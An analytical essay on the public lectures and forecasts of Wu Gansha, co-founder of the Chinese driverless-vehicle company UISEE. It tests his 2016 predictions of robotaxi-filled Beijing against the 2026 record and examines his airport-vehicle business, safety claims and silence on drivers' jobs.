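# Wu Gansha's public lectures on intelligent machines and the human future

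## Wu Gansha, the 一席 talk and his early lectures

Wu Gansha (吴甘沙) is a Chinese computer engineer who co-founded the driverless-vehicle company UISEE (驭势科技) in 2016 and still leads it. He comes from Zhejiang province and took both his degrees in computer science at Fudan University, graduating in 2000, according to 齐 (2026), in *驭势科技规模真不大！ 2025年营收仅3亿多元 董事长吴甘沙选这个赛道对吗？*. Before co-founding UISEE, he rose from engineer to Principal Engineer and managing director of Intel Labs China. He led Intel's long-range planning on big data and steered the lab towards 5G communications, smart computing and robotics, according to the speaker's biography in World Robot Conference's *WU Gansha*.

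Wu has also spoken to general audiences about intelligent machines, including at 一席 (Yixi), a Chinese platform that presents single speakers to a live audience and publishes the talks as online video. The name comes from a saying that one conversation with a wise person is worth ten years of reading. On its video channel, 一席 says it was founded in 2012 and has held events in over a dozen cities, with more than 1,000 speakers and more than 2 billion views. Keystone Academy's *Seeing More When Seeing Less* (2025) announced a joint event with 一席 for teenagers at a Beijing school, a ticketed six-hour programme of eight speakers in a performing arts centre. 一席 also publishes talks as text on the messaging service WeChat, where readers argue in the comments.

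The audience figures are promotional and deserve some suspicion. Keystone Academy says one 2018 talk by a cancer researcher drew more than 200 million views. That would be a tenth of 一席's total views to date, while the average is roughly 2 million per speaker. Even if the totals are inflated, a speaker there reaches far more people than any conference hall holds.

There is no known text or date for Wu's own 一席 talk, so his early views have to be drawn from the lectures and interviews whose words are on record.

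### A machine that is capital and labour at once

The fullest of these is a lecture on artificial intelligence in driving, which Wu gave on 8 December 2016 at the China Big Data Technology Conference in Beijing. The events site Huodongjia published a transcript. His listeners were mostly data specialists, so the lecture is more technical than a talk for the public, but its opening argument requires no technical background.

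It starts from traffic. Jams breed road rage, rage breeds accidents, and accidents breed more jams. A car stands idle 96% of the time, and in many large cities parking takes up more than 15% of the land, which pushes young people out to distant suburbs and makes their commutes longer. (Wu also said that drivers spend 30 to 35% of all the distance they cover looking for a parking space. That can hardly be true of driving in general, though it might be of a crowded city centre.)

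Ride-hailing apps were the fashionable remedy at the time, but Wu thought they could not work. They had cut transaction costs, the money and trouble of finding a ride, but not the cost of the car, fuel and driver's labour needed to provide it, and fares had gone up. Worse, the apps had brought hundreds of thousands of cars onto the road that would otherwise have stayed at home, making rush hour slower.

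Wu argued that artificial intelligence would do what the apps could not, because it merges the means of production with labour. A taxi is capital and its driver is labour, so a self-driving taxi combines the two. Here Wu comes closest to defining an intelligent machine, and he defines it by the labour cost it removes rather than by what it understands or feels. The idea was not just for the talk. 田 (2026) relates in *江湖已变，旧梦未改，吴甘沙的自动驾驶十年* that when UISEE listed in Hong Kong in 2026, its staff found the phrase "AI driver" in the company's first business plan, from 2016. Wu uses the term for a single driving system, sold as a service, that can run many kinds of vehicle.

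He predicted that the merger would let driverless cars travel in close, orderly ranks and use the road better, and that taxis would hardly need parking. In 10 to 15 years, he said, cars would no longer look like cars and would become moving rooms. One with a coffee machine would be a mobile Starbucks, and one with desks would be an office. He expected every industry involved in moving people or goods to need redefining, and he named taxis, parking, office buildings, services, logistics and finance. UISEE hoped that within two or three years it would be the first company in China to sell both assisted and fully driverless vehicles.

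The first step of the argument holds up well, because an app that matches riders with drivers still leaves a driver to pay. But removing the driver lowers the cost of a ride only if the machine costs less than the driver's wage, and in 2016 that was still uncertain, judging by Wu's own figures. The best lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to everything around the car, cost 700,000 yuan. UISEE's test car carried a coarser one at about a tenth of the price, and manufacturers were promising prices below $500 for orders of a million.

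Wu's claim that cheap rides would lead to clear roads is weaker. He had said a minute earlier that convenient rides brought out hundreds of thousands of extra cars. If so, cheaper and more convenient rides should bring out even more, and driverless cars can add to traffic even when empty. Tighter spacing and shared trips might make up for that, but Wu didn't estimate the effect of either.

Wu's argument depends on the end of driving as a job, because the saving comes from no longer paying drivers. Yet he says nothing in the lecture about what drivers would do next. He describes people in this future as passengers with free time.

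### What the machine lacked, and what could go wrong

The industry grades driving automation by level, and two of the levels matter for following Wu. At L2 the system steers and brakes but a human must watch the road throughout. At L4 it needs no human attention within a defined area or set of conditions. Companies often run L4 vehicles with a safety operator all the same, a person in or near the vehicle who takes over when it fails, so doing without that person is a harder test than earning the label. (UISEE had done without one at 21 airports by August 2026, by the count in 财联社's *AI司机能否成为“新劳动力”？* (2026).)

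In December 2016 UISEE was developing a highway car, which would count as L2, and small driverless vehicles. The highway car held the middle lane at 100 kilometres an hour, pulled out at 120 to pass a slow car, and moved back in. The driverless vehicles were meant for the last three kilometres between a metro station and home, or for parks, campuses, airports and golf courses. At the company's research base a passenger could already call one by phone, and when its battery ran low it would look for a parking space with a wireless charger.

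Wu was frank about how limited the intelligence inside these vehicles was. He called it weak AI, and his best illustration was finding the way. A person manages with a satellite position that is ten metres off, because people have common sense and cope with vague information. The machine has no such gift and must know where it is to within ten centimetres. So the engineers pile one method on another:

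- A precise satellite receiver works well in the open, but its signal jumps near buildings and disappears under Beijing's Xizhimen interchange.
- Paired cameras then take over and measure how far the car has moved from one frame to the next. Small errors add up, and trees with moving leaves confuse the measurement.
- To clear the accumulated error the car recognises road signs and matches them with signs stored in its map.
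- On highways, where signs may be a kilometre apart, it compares the texture of the road surface with a stored picture.

Wu concluded from this that data can often make up for a mediocre algorithm, but not always. A system that detects only the objects in its library will miss a cow on an Indian road, so it is better to label every point in the image as drivable or not. To enter a busy roundabout, a driver has to guess which of the other drivers are aggressive and which will give way. People also park a little further from an expensive BMW without being told to, and a machine that merely copies steering movements is unlikely to learn this. Wu treated common sense, reading other people's motives and unspoken knowledge as problems for engineers to work on, and he expected the techniques behind AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, to help.

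The dangers Wu described were failures of the machine itself. His main example was the Tesla crash of May 2016, in which a partially automated car drove under a lorry and killed its driver. Wu said glare had washed out the camera's picture. The software also recognised vehicles from behind, by their symmetry, pair of lights and the shadow underneath, but this lorry was side-on. He said deep learning, which works out its own features from large amounts of data, would do better. But the twenty best detectors of the day were right only 90 to 91% of the time, and they learned odd associations. Google had found that a network trained to recognise dumbbells generated images of them with a flesh-coloured arm attached. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of a school bus, too slightly for a human to notice, could also stop a network from recognising the bus.

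Wu was at his most careful when discussing how to prove that self-driving cars are safe. Tesla had defended its system by saying that it had covered 130 million miles with one death, against a world average of one per 60 million. Wu answered that a second death the next day would bring the figure to one per 65 million and erase the advantage. A standard calculation supports him. With a single death observed, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, so the record was consistent with either a dangerous system or an excellent one. He cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that showing a self-driving car to be safer than people would take 10 billion miles, or 500 years for one car. The 500 years must be a slip, since one car would have to average more than 2,000 miles an hour. The figure would fit a hundred cars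 running day and night at about 23 miles an hour. The correction strengthens Wu's case, because it makes road testing alone even less practical than he told his audience, and much of the testing has to be done in simulation, as he recommended.

Testing posed a further problem, because two identical cars that learn from different owners for a month are no longer the same. Wu left open how anyone could certify them. He closed by praising fleet learning, in which whatever one car sees passes at once to all the rest. This would spread a bad lesson as quickly as a good one, which seems a natural worry for someone who had just shown his audience the dumbbell with an arm, but he did not raise it.

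Wu does not name unemployment or loss of control as dangers. He only implies deliberate misuse, by including information security in his long list of components a driverless car needs.

### The retreat to fenced sites

By the following summer Wu had turned these doubts into a strategy, which he explained to Liu (2017) in *UISEE Finds a Shortcut for Driverless Cars*, an interview for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. He said AI was still "relatively weak". It did perfectly what people had taught it but could not handle anything new, because it could not reason by analogy or generalise from a single case. UISEE would therefore begin with slow vehicles on fixed sites such as airports and industrial parks. Engineers can test every condition in advance on a site that does not change, and a slow vehicle that hits something can stop before it does more damage. A closed site can also have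 its own signs, chargers and network coverage, at a time when even Beijing had patches of weak 4G. Wu said trials would start in the second half of 2017 and mass production was possible in 2018.

This is more cautious than the December lecture, which gave highway driving equal weight, and it makes sense as a way of limiting harm. The claim about testing every condition is too strong. 葛 (2026) reports in *驭势科技CEO谈机场无人驾驶* that by 2026 Wu himself was saying that at an airport 99.9 points of safety equal zero, and describing snowstorms that give engineers one chance a year to collect data.

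Wu was less careful elsewhere in the interview. Asked how a start-up could compete with Baidu, he said small firms lose very little by making mistakes, like a little steamboat whose crew does not fear capsizing. He presumably meant commercial mistakes, but the comparison is odd for a company that puts vehicles among pedestrians. He also cited a McKinsey estimate that removing human emotion and error from driving could cut road deaths by 90%. The estimate holds only if the machines make few fatal errors of their own, and he had spent a good part of the December lecture listing possible ones.

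Wu doesn't discuss jobs in the interview either. Liu asks in the introduction what driverless cars will do to employment, but none of the published questions to Wu raises the subject, so its absence here matters little. It matters more that he left jobs out in December, when he chose his own subjects. When he told Liu that driverless cars would save drivers' time, and that new businesses would grow out of it, he seems to have had motorists in mind, not people who drive for a living.

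Two other appearances left little on record. On 8 June 2016 Wu joined three other chief executives at Tsinghua University to discuss good practice in applying AI, after a talk by the investor Kai-Fu Lee on a "golden age" for AI. Chang, writing for the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, reported that nearly 200 people filled the hall but did not record which executive said what. In August 2017 Wu discussed the state and potential of AI with the roboticist Wang Tianmiao in a video for the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS). The published description, CEIBS's *Maximising Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives only the topic.

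There is almost no record of how the public received these lectures, and there are no view counts or published replies. The summary that Huodongjia printed above its transcript does show, in a small way, how his words changed as others repeated them. Wu had said that the internet could not lower production costs and that AI would have to fill that particular hole. The summary turns this into a much grander prediction that only AI can fill the holes the internet has dug.

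Wu's caution is easier to judge beside a public debate that the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (Wenhui Daily) staged in July 2017 between the humanities scholars Jiang Xiaoyuan and Yu Hai and the scientists Lin Longnian and Wei Hui. The headline of 文汇报's *人工智能* (2017) paired a sprint for original research with ethical "brakes". Wu would have agreed with Wei and Yu about the technology's limits. Wei said that people badly underestimate how complex human intelligence is until they try to imitate it, and Yu agreed that AI could still do rather little. But Yu also asked what AlphaGo's defeat of the champion Ke Jie had done to human dignity, and compared it to the blows from Copernicus, Marx and Freud. In a follow-up the next day in 文汇报 (2017), an engineer asked Yu about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. Yu replied that machines have intellect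 without consciousness, that a few creative minds will always escape the algorithms, and that humanity would not let its own creation end it. This is weak reassurance, because a machine could displace people without being conscious, and Yu trusted that humans would refuse without showing that they could. But he was answering a question about human survival, while Wu, in the lecture and the interview, was asking whether the car would detect the lorry.

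## The forecast of driverless cities and what happened by 2026

Wu made bolder predictions about cities than about driverless cars themselves. In UISEE's early years, he pictured Beijing in 2026 with only one million private cars on its streets and two million driverless taxis running around the clock. Algorithms would send the taxis wherever people needed them, traffic jams would disappear, and idle parking spaces would become public green land. 田 recalls this picture in a profile of Wu's ten years at UISEE but doesn't say when or where Wu first described it. In his December 2016 lecture, Wu described the same elements without these numbers and said the change would take 10 to 15 years, which puts 2026 at the early end of his range.

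### Parked cars and moving cars

Wu told that audience that a car stands idle 96% of the time, which means it moves for about 58 minutes a day. Ratti (2020), in *Car-parking space*, puts the idle share at 95%, close to Wu's figure. Wu added that each car needs two parking spaces, presumably one at home and one wherever it goes. A taxi that carries passengers for ten hours a day does the work of about ten such cars, and it drives on to the next passenger instead of parking. A city that relies on such taxis therefore needs fewer cars and parking spaces, and can use the land for something else.

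A daily average doesn't account for rush hour, when many people want a car at once. If half of all cars were out at half past eight, one taxi could replace only two of them. The real share may be much lower. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-news service, reports that only about 10% of vehicles are on the road in the morning and evening peaks. If that holds for Beijing, one taxi could still replace up to ten cars, and two million taxis would be more than enough for a city of just over 20 million people. However, the taxis would need parking at night. With one space for each taxi and Wu's two for each private car, his Beijing would still need four million spaces, and only the spaces beyond that number could become parkland.

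The parking forecast therefore holds even at rush hour. The congestion forecast is more doubtful, because the taxis mostly replace parked cars. If people still travel alone and at the same time, they need as many moving cars as before, and taxis also drive empty between passengers. Suppose 100,000 people who are driving alone switch to taxis that spend a quarter of their driving time empty. They would need about 133,000 taxis on the road, a third more vehicles than before. Shared rides would cancel the increase if each occupied taxi carried an average of 1.33 people, and closer spacing between vehicles might also offset it. Wu told Liu in 2017 that jams would disappear once half of all transport was driverless, but he gave no calculation.

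Dispatch by algorithm can't remove the excess demand either. *What if the city ran Waze and you had to obey it?*, an essay on central route planning, describes a highway that can carry 2,000 cars an hour when 3,000 drivers want to use it. If they all try, traffic becomes stop-and-go and capacity drops to 1,200 an hour or worse. An algorithm that holds back the surplus can restore the 2,000. But 1,000 drivers still have to wait, go another way or stay at home, and somebody has to decide which ones, a problem that Wu's picture leaves out.

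The forecast also depends on most owners giving up their cars. Taxis would have to cost less than driving a car the owner has already paid for, and be available at busy times such as a wet Monday morning. Beijing rations licence plates by lottery, according to Sixth Tone's *Researchers Say AI Will Free Beijing of Traffic Jams*, so an owner there who gave up a car might also lose the plate. That is probably a reason to keep a car that is rarely driven. Cheap fares would also add traffic, as Wu said ride-hailing had done. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotaxi on the Road*, a report for Boston Consulting Group, that robotaxis (self-driving taxis) draw riders from public transport and add new trips.

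All of this was already being discussed publicly when Wu was lecturing. Streetsblog Chicago's *Tesla's Vision for the Future of Autonomous Cars Should Scare Us* (2016) described shared fleets that free vast amounts of land as the best case in an enormous range of outcomes, with the result depending on whether people stopped owning cars individually. Wu predicted that this best case would happen by a specific date.

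### Beijing in 2026

The forecast missed by a factor of hundreds. By February 2026 two of China's main robotaxi operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, had each passed 1,000 vehicles, according to China Services Info's *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet*. Some of these vehicles are outside Beijing, and some are outside China, since WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi. Pony.ai's target for 2026 is more than 3,000 vehicles, and 3,000 would be 0.15% of Wu's two million even if all of them operated in Beijing.

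Even a very generous upper estimate gives much the same result. China has issued a little over 20,000 licences for testing and demonstrating autonomous vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency's *L2 ADAS Penetration in Beijing New Cars Hits 77.5% in H1 2026* (2026). If every licence belonged to a robotaxi in Beijing, the city would have 1% of the fleet Wu imagined. The industry's ambitions are also smaller than his. 李 (2026), in *2026北京国际车展*, reports that the ride-hailing company Caocao wants to have put 100,000 robotaxis on the road by 2030. That is a twentieth of Wu's number, four years later and spread over many cities.

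The number of private cars in Beijing has not fallen to the one million Wu forecast. The city had more than 1.3 million new-energy vehicles alone in January 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That figure includes buses and taxis but excludes petrol cars, so the number of private cars is almost certainly well above Wu's forecast. Beijing is also still adding parking, which Wu expected it to dig up. Its traffic plan for 2026 adds 20,000 spaces in the central area and opens another 10,000 through time-sharing (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

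Automation has reached Beijing's drivers through the cars they buy for themselves. In the first half of 2026, 77.5% of new cars in the city had L2 systems, which a human must still supervise. Driverless shuttles run regularly at Beijing's two big airports and at several tourist sites.

Estimates of how much land driverless cars could free still come from models. *An Exploration of the Potential of Urban Linear Space*, published in July 2026, estimates the road space that Beijing might gain from full autonomy. Guo's earlier *Perspective View of Driverless Cars in Beijing* estimated that the city could gain up to 168 square kilometres of land and save 5.3 million hours of travel a day. In Guo's scenario, driverless vehicles would take passengers from their doors to stations and so feed public transport, whereas Wu's taxis might compete with it. Guo also estimated that driverless vehicles would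 release 320,000 workers from their jobs, a group missing from the picture that 田 attributes to Wu.

Many others were also wrong. 田 recalls that Japan's government wanted large-scale automated driving on motorways by 2020, and that Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of that year. Wu described Tesla in 2026 as still at L2. Musk's million was for Tesla's whole business, whereas Wu predicted twice as many in one city but allowed more time.

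In his 2016 lectures, Wu predicted that Beijing's traffic jams would end in about ten years. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was hardly more modest in 2022. He said that China's largest cities would need no limits on buying or driving cars within five years, and that congestion would be basically solved within ten, according to Xinmin Weekly (2022). Wu wanted fewer cars, but Li proposed smarter traffic signals that would let people own more. Baidu had some evidence that this could work. In the centre of Baoding, its system had cut a congestion index by 6% while the number of vehicles grew by 7% a year. But in Baidu's own simulation, traffic efficiency rose by only 15 to 30% even if every junction in a city had the system, and growth in the number of cars could cancel that gain in a few years.

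A more charitable view is that Wu was early. Moavenzadeh (2026), in *RoboTaxi Reboot*, judges that the technology was not ready in 2016 but was mature by 2025, and cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This may prove right about the number of robotaxis. But the law can be used to excuse any late forecast, including one that never comes true. Lateness also explains only the shortage of robotaxis, because even two million of them would face the same rush hour in 2046.

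### The carmakers and the airport

UISEE had turned away from city streets long before 2026. When the company started, Wu wrote a widely circulated essay warning the traditional car industry that its opponent was a new era, and that a latecomer could overturn the glory of generations at a stroke. He and his team then offered carmakers a complete driving system. The carmakers saw a little-known firm that wanted to replace them, and many of the talks went badly. The essay is unlikely to have helped. 田 says Wu learned from this that customers don't sign up just because a supplier has better technology.

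UISEE tried robotaxis, driverless minibuses, delivery vehicles and developing a whole car, but scaled them all back. Each needed a lot of money, and nobody in the industry had yet shown that any of them could be profitable. In 2018, UISEE and a carmaker did deliver a prototype of a self-parking L4 car to members of the public in the city of Liuzhou, according to *Global Offering*, UISEE's share prospectus of May 2026.

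田 presents Hong Kong International Airport as the place where UISEE found its direction. Wu had already explained the case for fenced sites in 2017, but the company was now prepared to drop more of its other work to pursue it. In 2019, after two years of work together, the airport demanded vehicles with no safety operator, because otherwise they would not really cut its costs. Wu had made the same argument in 2016.

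UISEE put all its resources into the project. To win the airport's confidence, it ran one vehicle without a trailer at three or four in the morning, when traffic was lightest, while the airport official in charge followed the whole way. 田 concedes that this did not show UISEE could run a fleet, but it gave the company more time. UISEE then began what it called "Operation Dungeon". In each round, about 40 developers and testers worked in three shifts around the clock, testing by day and fixing faults by night. A fault could be as small as the system misreading one stretch of road in a certain light. Over several years at the airport, UISEE went through more than a hundred versions of its software and fixed thousands of bugs.

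Driverless vehicles were introduced gradually even within the restricted area of Hong Kong's airport. *Airport Autonomous Transport System at Hong Kong International Airport* (Airport Authority Hong Kong, 2021) lists feasibility studies in 2018 and a trial in June 2019 on a road away from the aircraft stands. According to the airport, the baggage tractor went into live operation on 30 December 2019, after more than a year and a half of testing. Its first route was a dedicated road, and cargo towing through a tunnel between two aprons followed only in 2022, according to *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport*, by the city's aviation regulator, HKCAD.

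In December 2016 Wu hoped to bring driverless vehicles to market within two to three years. If the tractor counts, he missed that target by three weeks, which is much closer than the Beijing forecast came. But 田 does not say when the last safety operator left, and that may have been well after the tractor went into service.

In 2020 investors pulled back from the whole industry, and UISEE ran short of money. It lost orders it had been expecting and cut its spending, and Wu remembers the period as the most painful in the company's history. According to its prospectus, UISEE signed no funding agreement between November 2017 and 28 December 2020, when it signed a round that brought in 616 million yuan, nearly twice as much as its two earlier rounds together. By then the tractor had been running for a year, which probably helped it raise the money. The company also gave up building cars and operating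 fleets, because both made customers wary, and decided to supply only the AI driver.

Wu now says UISEE chose airports because of cost. In Gasgoo's *L4 Autonomous Driving Starts to Do the Math*, he compares an early driverless system to a golden shovel, so expensive that its owner has to dig in rich mines first. The explanation is good, but it makes the path look more planned than it does in 田's account, where UISEE tried half a dozen markets and succeeded in one.

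Hong Kong's airport now runs more than 70 driverless vehicles, including tractors, patrol cars and staff buses, which have covered more than 3 million kilometres, according to International Airport Review's *Hong Kong Airport leads world with autonomous vehicle fleet*. But UISEE had deployed only about 1,400 L4 vehicles and kits in total by May 2026, and Wu estimates that a low single-digit percentage of airport vehicles are automated. The company has lost money since it was founded.

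Driverless vehicles are taking much longer to reach public roads. The Standard's *Airport Island cleared for fully driverless vehicle trials* (2026) reports that Hong Kong did not approve trials with nobody on board on Airport Island's roads until July 2026. That was six and a half years after the tractor started work nearby. Some of the delay is regulatory, since open roads need permits while closed sites generally face no regulatory restrictions, according to UISEE.

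Wu's Beijing forecast was therefore wrong about the date, place and scale. Driverless vehicles did start working on closed sites, but that fulfils the plan he described in 2017 and shouldn't count as partial success for a forecast about city streets.

### The era that ends in 2036

Wu has a longer timetable that is still running. By 田's account he divides the history of AI since its birth in 1956 into three eras: the PC from 1976 to 1996, the internet from 1996 to 2016, and AI from 2016 to 2036. The scheme is odd as a history of AI, since it skips the first twenty years and names two of the eras after something else. It works better as a history of computing, though the equal blocks look chosen for neatness, and the last one opens in the year Wu co-founded his company. (It was also the year of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, which is a better reason.)

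Within the present era, Wu separates AI that handles information, such as search, language models and software agents, from physical AI, which acts in the material world through vehicles and robots. The split matters for testing his scheme because almost any progress in AI before 2036 would fit the label "AI era". By 2026 the informational half is hardly in dispute, but the physical half, on which Wu has staked his company, could still fail.

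Strong evidence for Wu's forecast would be driverless vehicles on ordinary streets, cheap and numerous enough that people own fewer cars. This would take fast but not inconceivable growth. If China had 5,000 robotaxis in 2026 and the number doubled every year, it would pass two million in 2035, just within Wu's era, though that total would cover the whole country and not only Beijing. It would count against the forecast if growth stalled in the tens of thousands, or if driverless machines in 2036 still worked mainly on fenced-off sites and most people's experience of physical AI was a car that steered itself while they watched the road.

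## What he says now about machine labour and safety

In August 2026 UISEE held an event at the airport in Urumqi, in China's far north-west, to mark 1.6 million kilometres of driverless work there. Wu gave a speech and answered reporters' questions. His company had listed in Hong Kong three months earlier, so he had shareholders to persuade as well as the public. According to *国仁对话驭势科技吴甘沙* (国仁, 2026), he said the AI driver is in essence not a product but "new labour".

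### A driver for hire

田 describes an arrangement in which the customer keeps the vehicle and the site, and UISEE supplies the driving software, updates and upkeep for a recurring fee. Wu told 财联社 that the fee could depend on the number of AI drivers, the distance they cover or the hours they work. 俞 (2026) reports in *驭势科技加速AI司机商业化兑现与全球化布局* that UISEE formally launched the subscription in 2026. Wu compared the subscription to hiring human drivers as needed.

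Wu hopes to have a million AI drivers at work within five to ten years. At his suggested price of about $10,000 a year each, they would bring in $10 billion a year. UISEE's total was about 1,400 in May 2026. To reach a million, it would have to almost double every year for ten years, or nearly quadruple every year for five. UISEE reports in its prospectus that its main line of business supplied 117 vehicles in 2023, 204 in 2024 and 216 in 2025. The 6% growth in 2025 is far below the pace required, and the outcome of Wu's Beijing forecast is another reason not to rely on the million figure.

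The subscription has hardly begun to earn money. UISEE expects it to grow out of the operation and maintenance services it already sells, which brought in 7.4 million yuan in 2025, about 2% of its revenue of 328.3 million. The company lost 230.2 million yuan that year. Wu and the shareholders grouped with him held 32.35% of the company at its listing, a stake worth roughly HK$3.2 billion at the offer price, so he has a lot to gain if investors believe in "new labour". The phrase helps because it can lead them to compare UISEE's sales with what drivers are paid worldwide rather than with what airports spend on tractors.

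UISEE's market share also depends on how the market is defined. In 2025 it earned 90.5% of the revenue from L4 commercial vehicles at airports in Greater China and 31.7% at factories, but only 3.1% across all closed sites, which also include mines and ports. Airports and factories together can therefore make up no more than about a tenth of that larger market.

### The people who drove

In his published interviews of August 2026, Wu still doesn't mention drivers' jobs. He doesn't say what should happen to people whose work the machines take over, or discuss retraining, wages or who should share in the gains. The reporters came from business and motoring outlets and may not have asked, and Wu may have discussed the subject elsewhere. But he chose the word "labour" himself, which makes the omission harder to overlook. He did describe the hardship of founders, comparing them to squirrel fish,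 a dish that the cook slashes and deep-fries but still serves with its head held high.

The closest he comes to an answer is the shortage of workers. He told 财联社 that he was looking for overseas markets where people are "dear and scarce", and UISEE presents its technology to investors as a remedy for staff shortages and harsh conditions. If an airport can't find drivers, a machine can fill the empty post without anyone losing a job, but if the airport can find them and wants to cut costs, the machine replaces somebody. Hong Kong's airport wanted to remove the safety operators because of cost. Gasgoo's *UISEE Partners with Lufthansa to Launch Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that UISEE and the airline plan an L4 project at Munich's airport, which may show whether shortage or cost matters more in Europe.

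A vehicle that works around the clock needs 168 hours of driving a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks. At the $10,000 a year Wu suggests, the AI driver would cost about $2,400 for each full-time job it replaced. Few vehicles run without a break, so four jobs is an upper estimate. A driver in a rich country earns many times $2,400. The customer and UISEE would divide the difference, and the driver would get none of it unless a union or a government intervened. Drivers might still gain from not having to work nights on an icy airfield, and it is a little odd that Wu doesn't emphasise this more.

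Perhaps some drivers could find new work looking after the machines, but Wu's business needs that work to shrink as well. According to Gasgoo, he imagined 100,000 AI drivers at 10,000 locations and said the model could not grow if engineers had to spend two months at each. Even one engineer per site would mean almost 1,700 years of work, and UISEE had 227 people in research and development at the end of 2025. The company is also working on automatic hitching, charging and loading, since a driverless tractor saves less money if it still needs a large crew.

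### Fifty-two tractors in Urumqi

Urumqi airport is the obvious place to look for the saving. UISEE started talking to the airport in 2020 and began large-scale driverless operation there in April 2025, according to 国仁. In August 2026, 52 driverless tractors were carrying more than 90% of the freight and mail between the cargo stations and the apron, the paved area where aircraft park, according to 葛. They move up to 800 trailers a day, about 15 per tractor. Twenty driverless buses also serve 13 stops.

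The airport puts the operating cost of a conventional fuel tractor at about 2.2 yuan per kilometre and that of an electric driverless vehicle at about 0.8, a fall of 64%. The airport changed the energy source as well as removing the driver, so the figures can't separate the two effects. Gasgoo warns against attributing the saving to driverless operation alone, and adds that a proper comparison would include the costs of vehicles, sensors, software, depreciation and maintenance.

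The figures may leave out drivers' pay. If the 52 tractors drove all of the fleet's 1.6 million kilometres, each covered about 31,000, which took well over a year. At 2.2 yuan per kilometre, a fuel tractor would have cost about 68,000 yuan to run over that distance. That would hardly pay for the fuel and one driver, and a tractor that works in shifts needs several drivers. The 2.2 yuan is therefore probably fuel and upkeep, and an airport might get much of the saving by buying electric tractors and keeping its drivers.

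The saving is also small compared with the price of the machines. At 1.4 yuan per kilometre, it comes to about 2.2 million yuan over 1.6 million kilometres. UISEE's vehicle business earned an average of about 870,000 yuan per vehicle in 2025, excluding operation and maintenance services. At that price, 52 tractors would cost 45 million yuan. Urumqi may have paid less, and would have needed to buy tractors of some kind anyway. Still, the investment is hard to justify unless it also saves on wages. To measure that saving, the airport would have to compare a driverless tractor with the same electric tractor driven by a person, and include UISEE's fees and the cost of the staff who monitor the fleet.

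### Why 99.9 counts as zero

Wu's argument about safety starts from the harm a mistake can do. He said in Urumqi that people can correct an error in the space of bits and start again, but that a small error in the world of atoms may be a devastating disaster. He remarked that 99.9 points of safety at an airport equal zero, because a vehicle that misjudges its position could stray onto a taxiway and into the path of an aircraft.

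葛 reports that Wu has in mind the hazards of the apron, which has no lane markings for a vehicle to follow and where aircraft taking off and landing badly disrupt its satellite positioning. Falling snow creates false points in the lidar data, so the software struggles to tell obstacles from open ground. Snow on the ground buries the pedestrian markings that might have helped. Temperatures fall below minus 20 degrees in blizzards, and the ground reaches 60 or 70 in summer. Wu also told 国仁 that ordinary perception software can't make sense of some things on an apron, such as the cones that protect aircraft engines, fuel trucks and lifting platforms.

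A high success rate can still be too low. Suppose that each of the 800 trailer movements on a peak day had a 99.9% chance of going right. On average, 0.8 of them would go wrong (800 × 0.001), and if the failures were independent, the chance of at least one that day would be 55%. No airport could accept that if a failure meant a tractor on a taxiway, though it might if a failure meant a trailer arriving ten minutes late.

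Wu's slogan doesn't distinguish between these cases. Gasgoo quotes another version, about reliability, in which even 99 out of 100 is a zero because customers will struggle to use a system that has a serious problem one day in a hundred. Taken literally, the slogan would mean that every human driver also scores zero. It works as a warning to engineers, but an airport needs to know how often the vehicles have serious accidents and how that compares with human drivers. Wu doesn't give that rate in these interviews.

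Wu does give distances, which 财联社 reports as more than 6 million driverless kilometres at airports and 10.2 million in all. His 2016 warning about Tesla's short record applies to them too. Even if UISEE's vehicles had covered all 10.2 million kilometres without a serious accident, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one per 3.4 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet as busy as Urumqi's would have a serious accident about every three years. UISEE nevertheless tells investors that its system should ultimately outperform the best human drivers more than 100 times over in safety, cost, longevity and several other respects. Showing this for safety would take a far longer record, and it is unclear what the claim would mean for longevity.

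### Bits and atoms

Wu's division of AI into digital and physical halves rests on the same contrast. *UISEE Technology sees growing commercial demand for fully autonomous driving solutions* (Tan, 2026) introduces an interview with him by suggesting that AI's next big win could be machines working in the physical world. So far the digital half has spread much faster. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had hundreds of millions of weekly users three years after its release in November 2022, while UISEE, the leader in its field, supplied 216 vehicles in 2025. Comparing the world's best-known chatbot with one maker of airport vehicles exaggerates the gap. But physical AI is still harder to expand, because each additional driverless tractor needs a factory to build it, a site to work on and someone to rescue it when it stops, while an additional chatbot user needs only a share of a data centre.

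UISEE's sales show that physical AI can spread quickly when a person stays in charge. In 2025 the company delivered about 7,800 driving kits to a single carmaker, part of an order for 30,000. These can't have been L4 kits, because UISEE's L4 total was only about 1,400 the following May. Its average revenue per kit fell from about 290,000 yuan in 2024 to about 1,300 in 2025. Because these cheap kits help a human to drive, they aren't the new labour that Wu describes.

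The two halves are also less separate than his scheme suggests. Wu wants to put vision-language models, which connect images with words and general knowledge, into airport vehicles to help them interpret unfamiliar objects. He told 国仁 that UISEE aims to combine such models with other ways of learning within two to three years. This could speed up the physical half, though engineers would still have to wait for snowfall to test the vehicles in snow.

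As an account of AI's risks, the contrast between bits and atoms understates the harm software can do. A programmer can rerun a failed simulation, but nobody can take back stolen medical records or undo an attack on a hospital's computers. Wu was talking about airports, though, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a theory of AI risk. In these interviews he is concerned with whether a vehicle will hit something. He doesn't discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), loss of human control or deliberate misuse, so we can't tell whether he thinks those dangers are small. The prospectus mentions software that may gradually approach human cognitive abilities, but as a development target, not a danger.

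Wu mentions regulation mainly as a condition of doing business. He told 财联社 that billing can begin once UISEE and its partners have completed certification and delivered the system. The industry is still working on tests for airport vehicles. An unnamed person involved told Gasgoo that the current plan keeps 42 general test scenarios and adds 28 for airports. Seventy scenarios are a sensible minimum, but a fixed list is likely to miss the rare combinations of snow, glare and lost positioning that worry Wu most.

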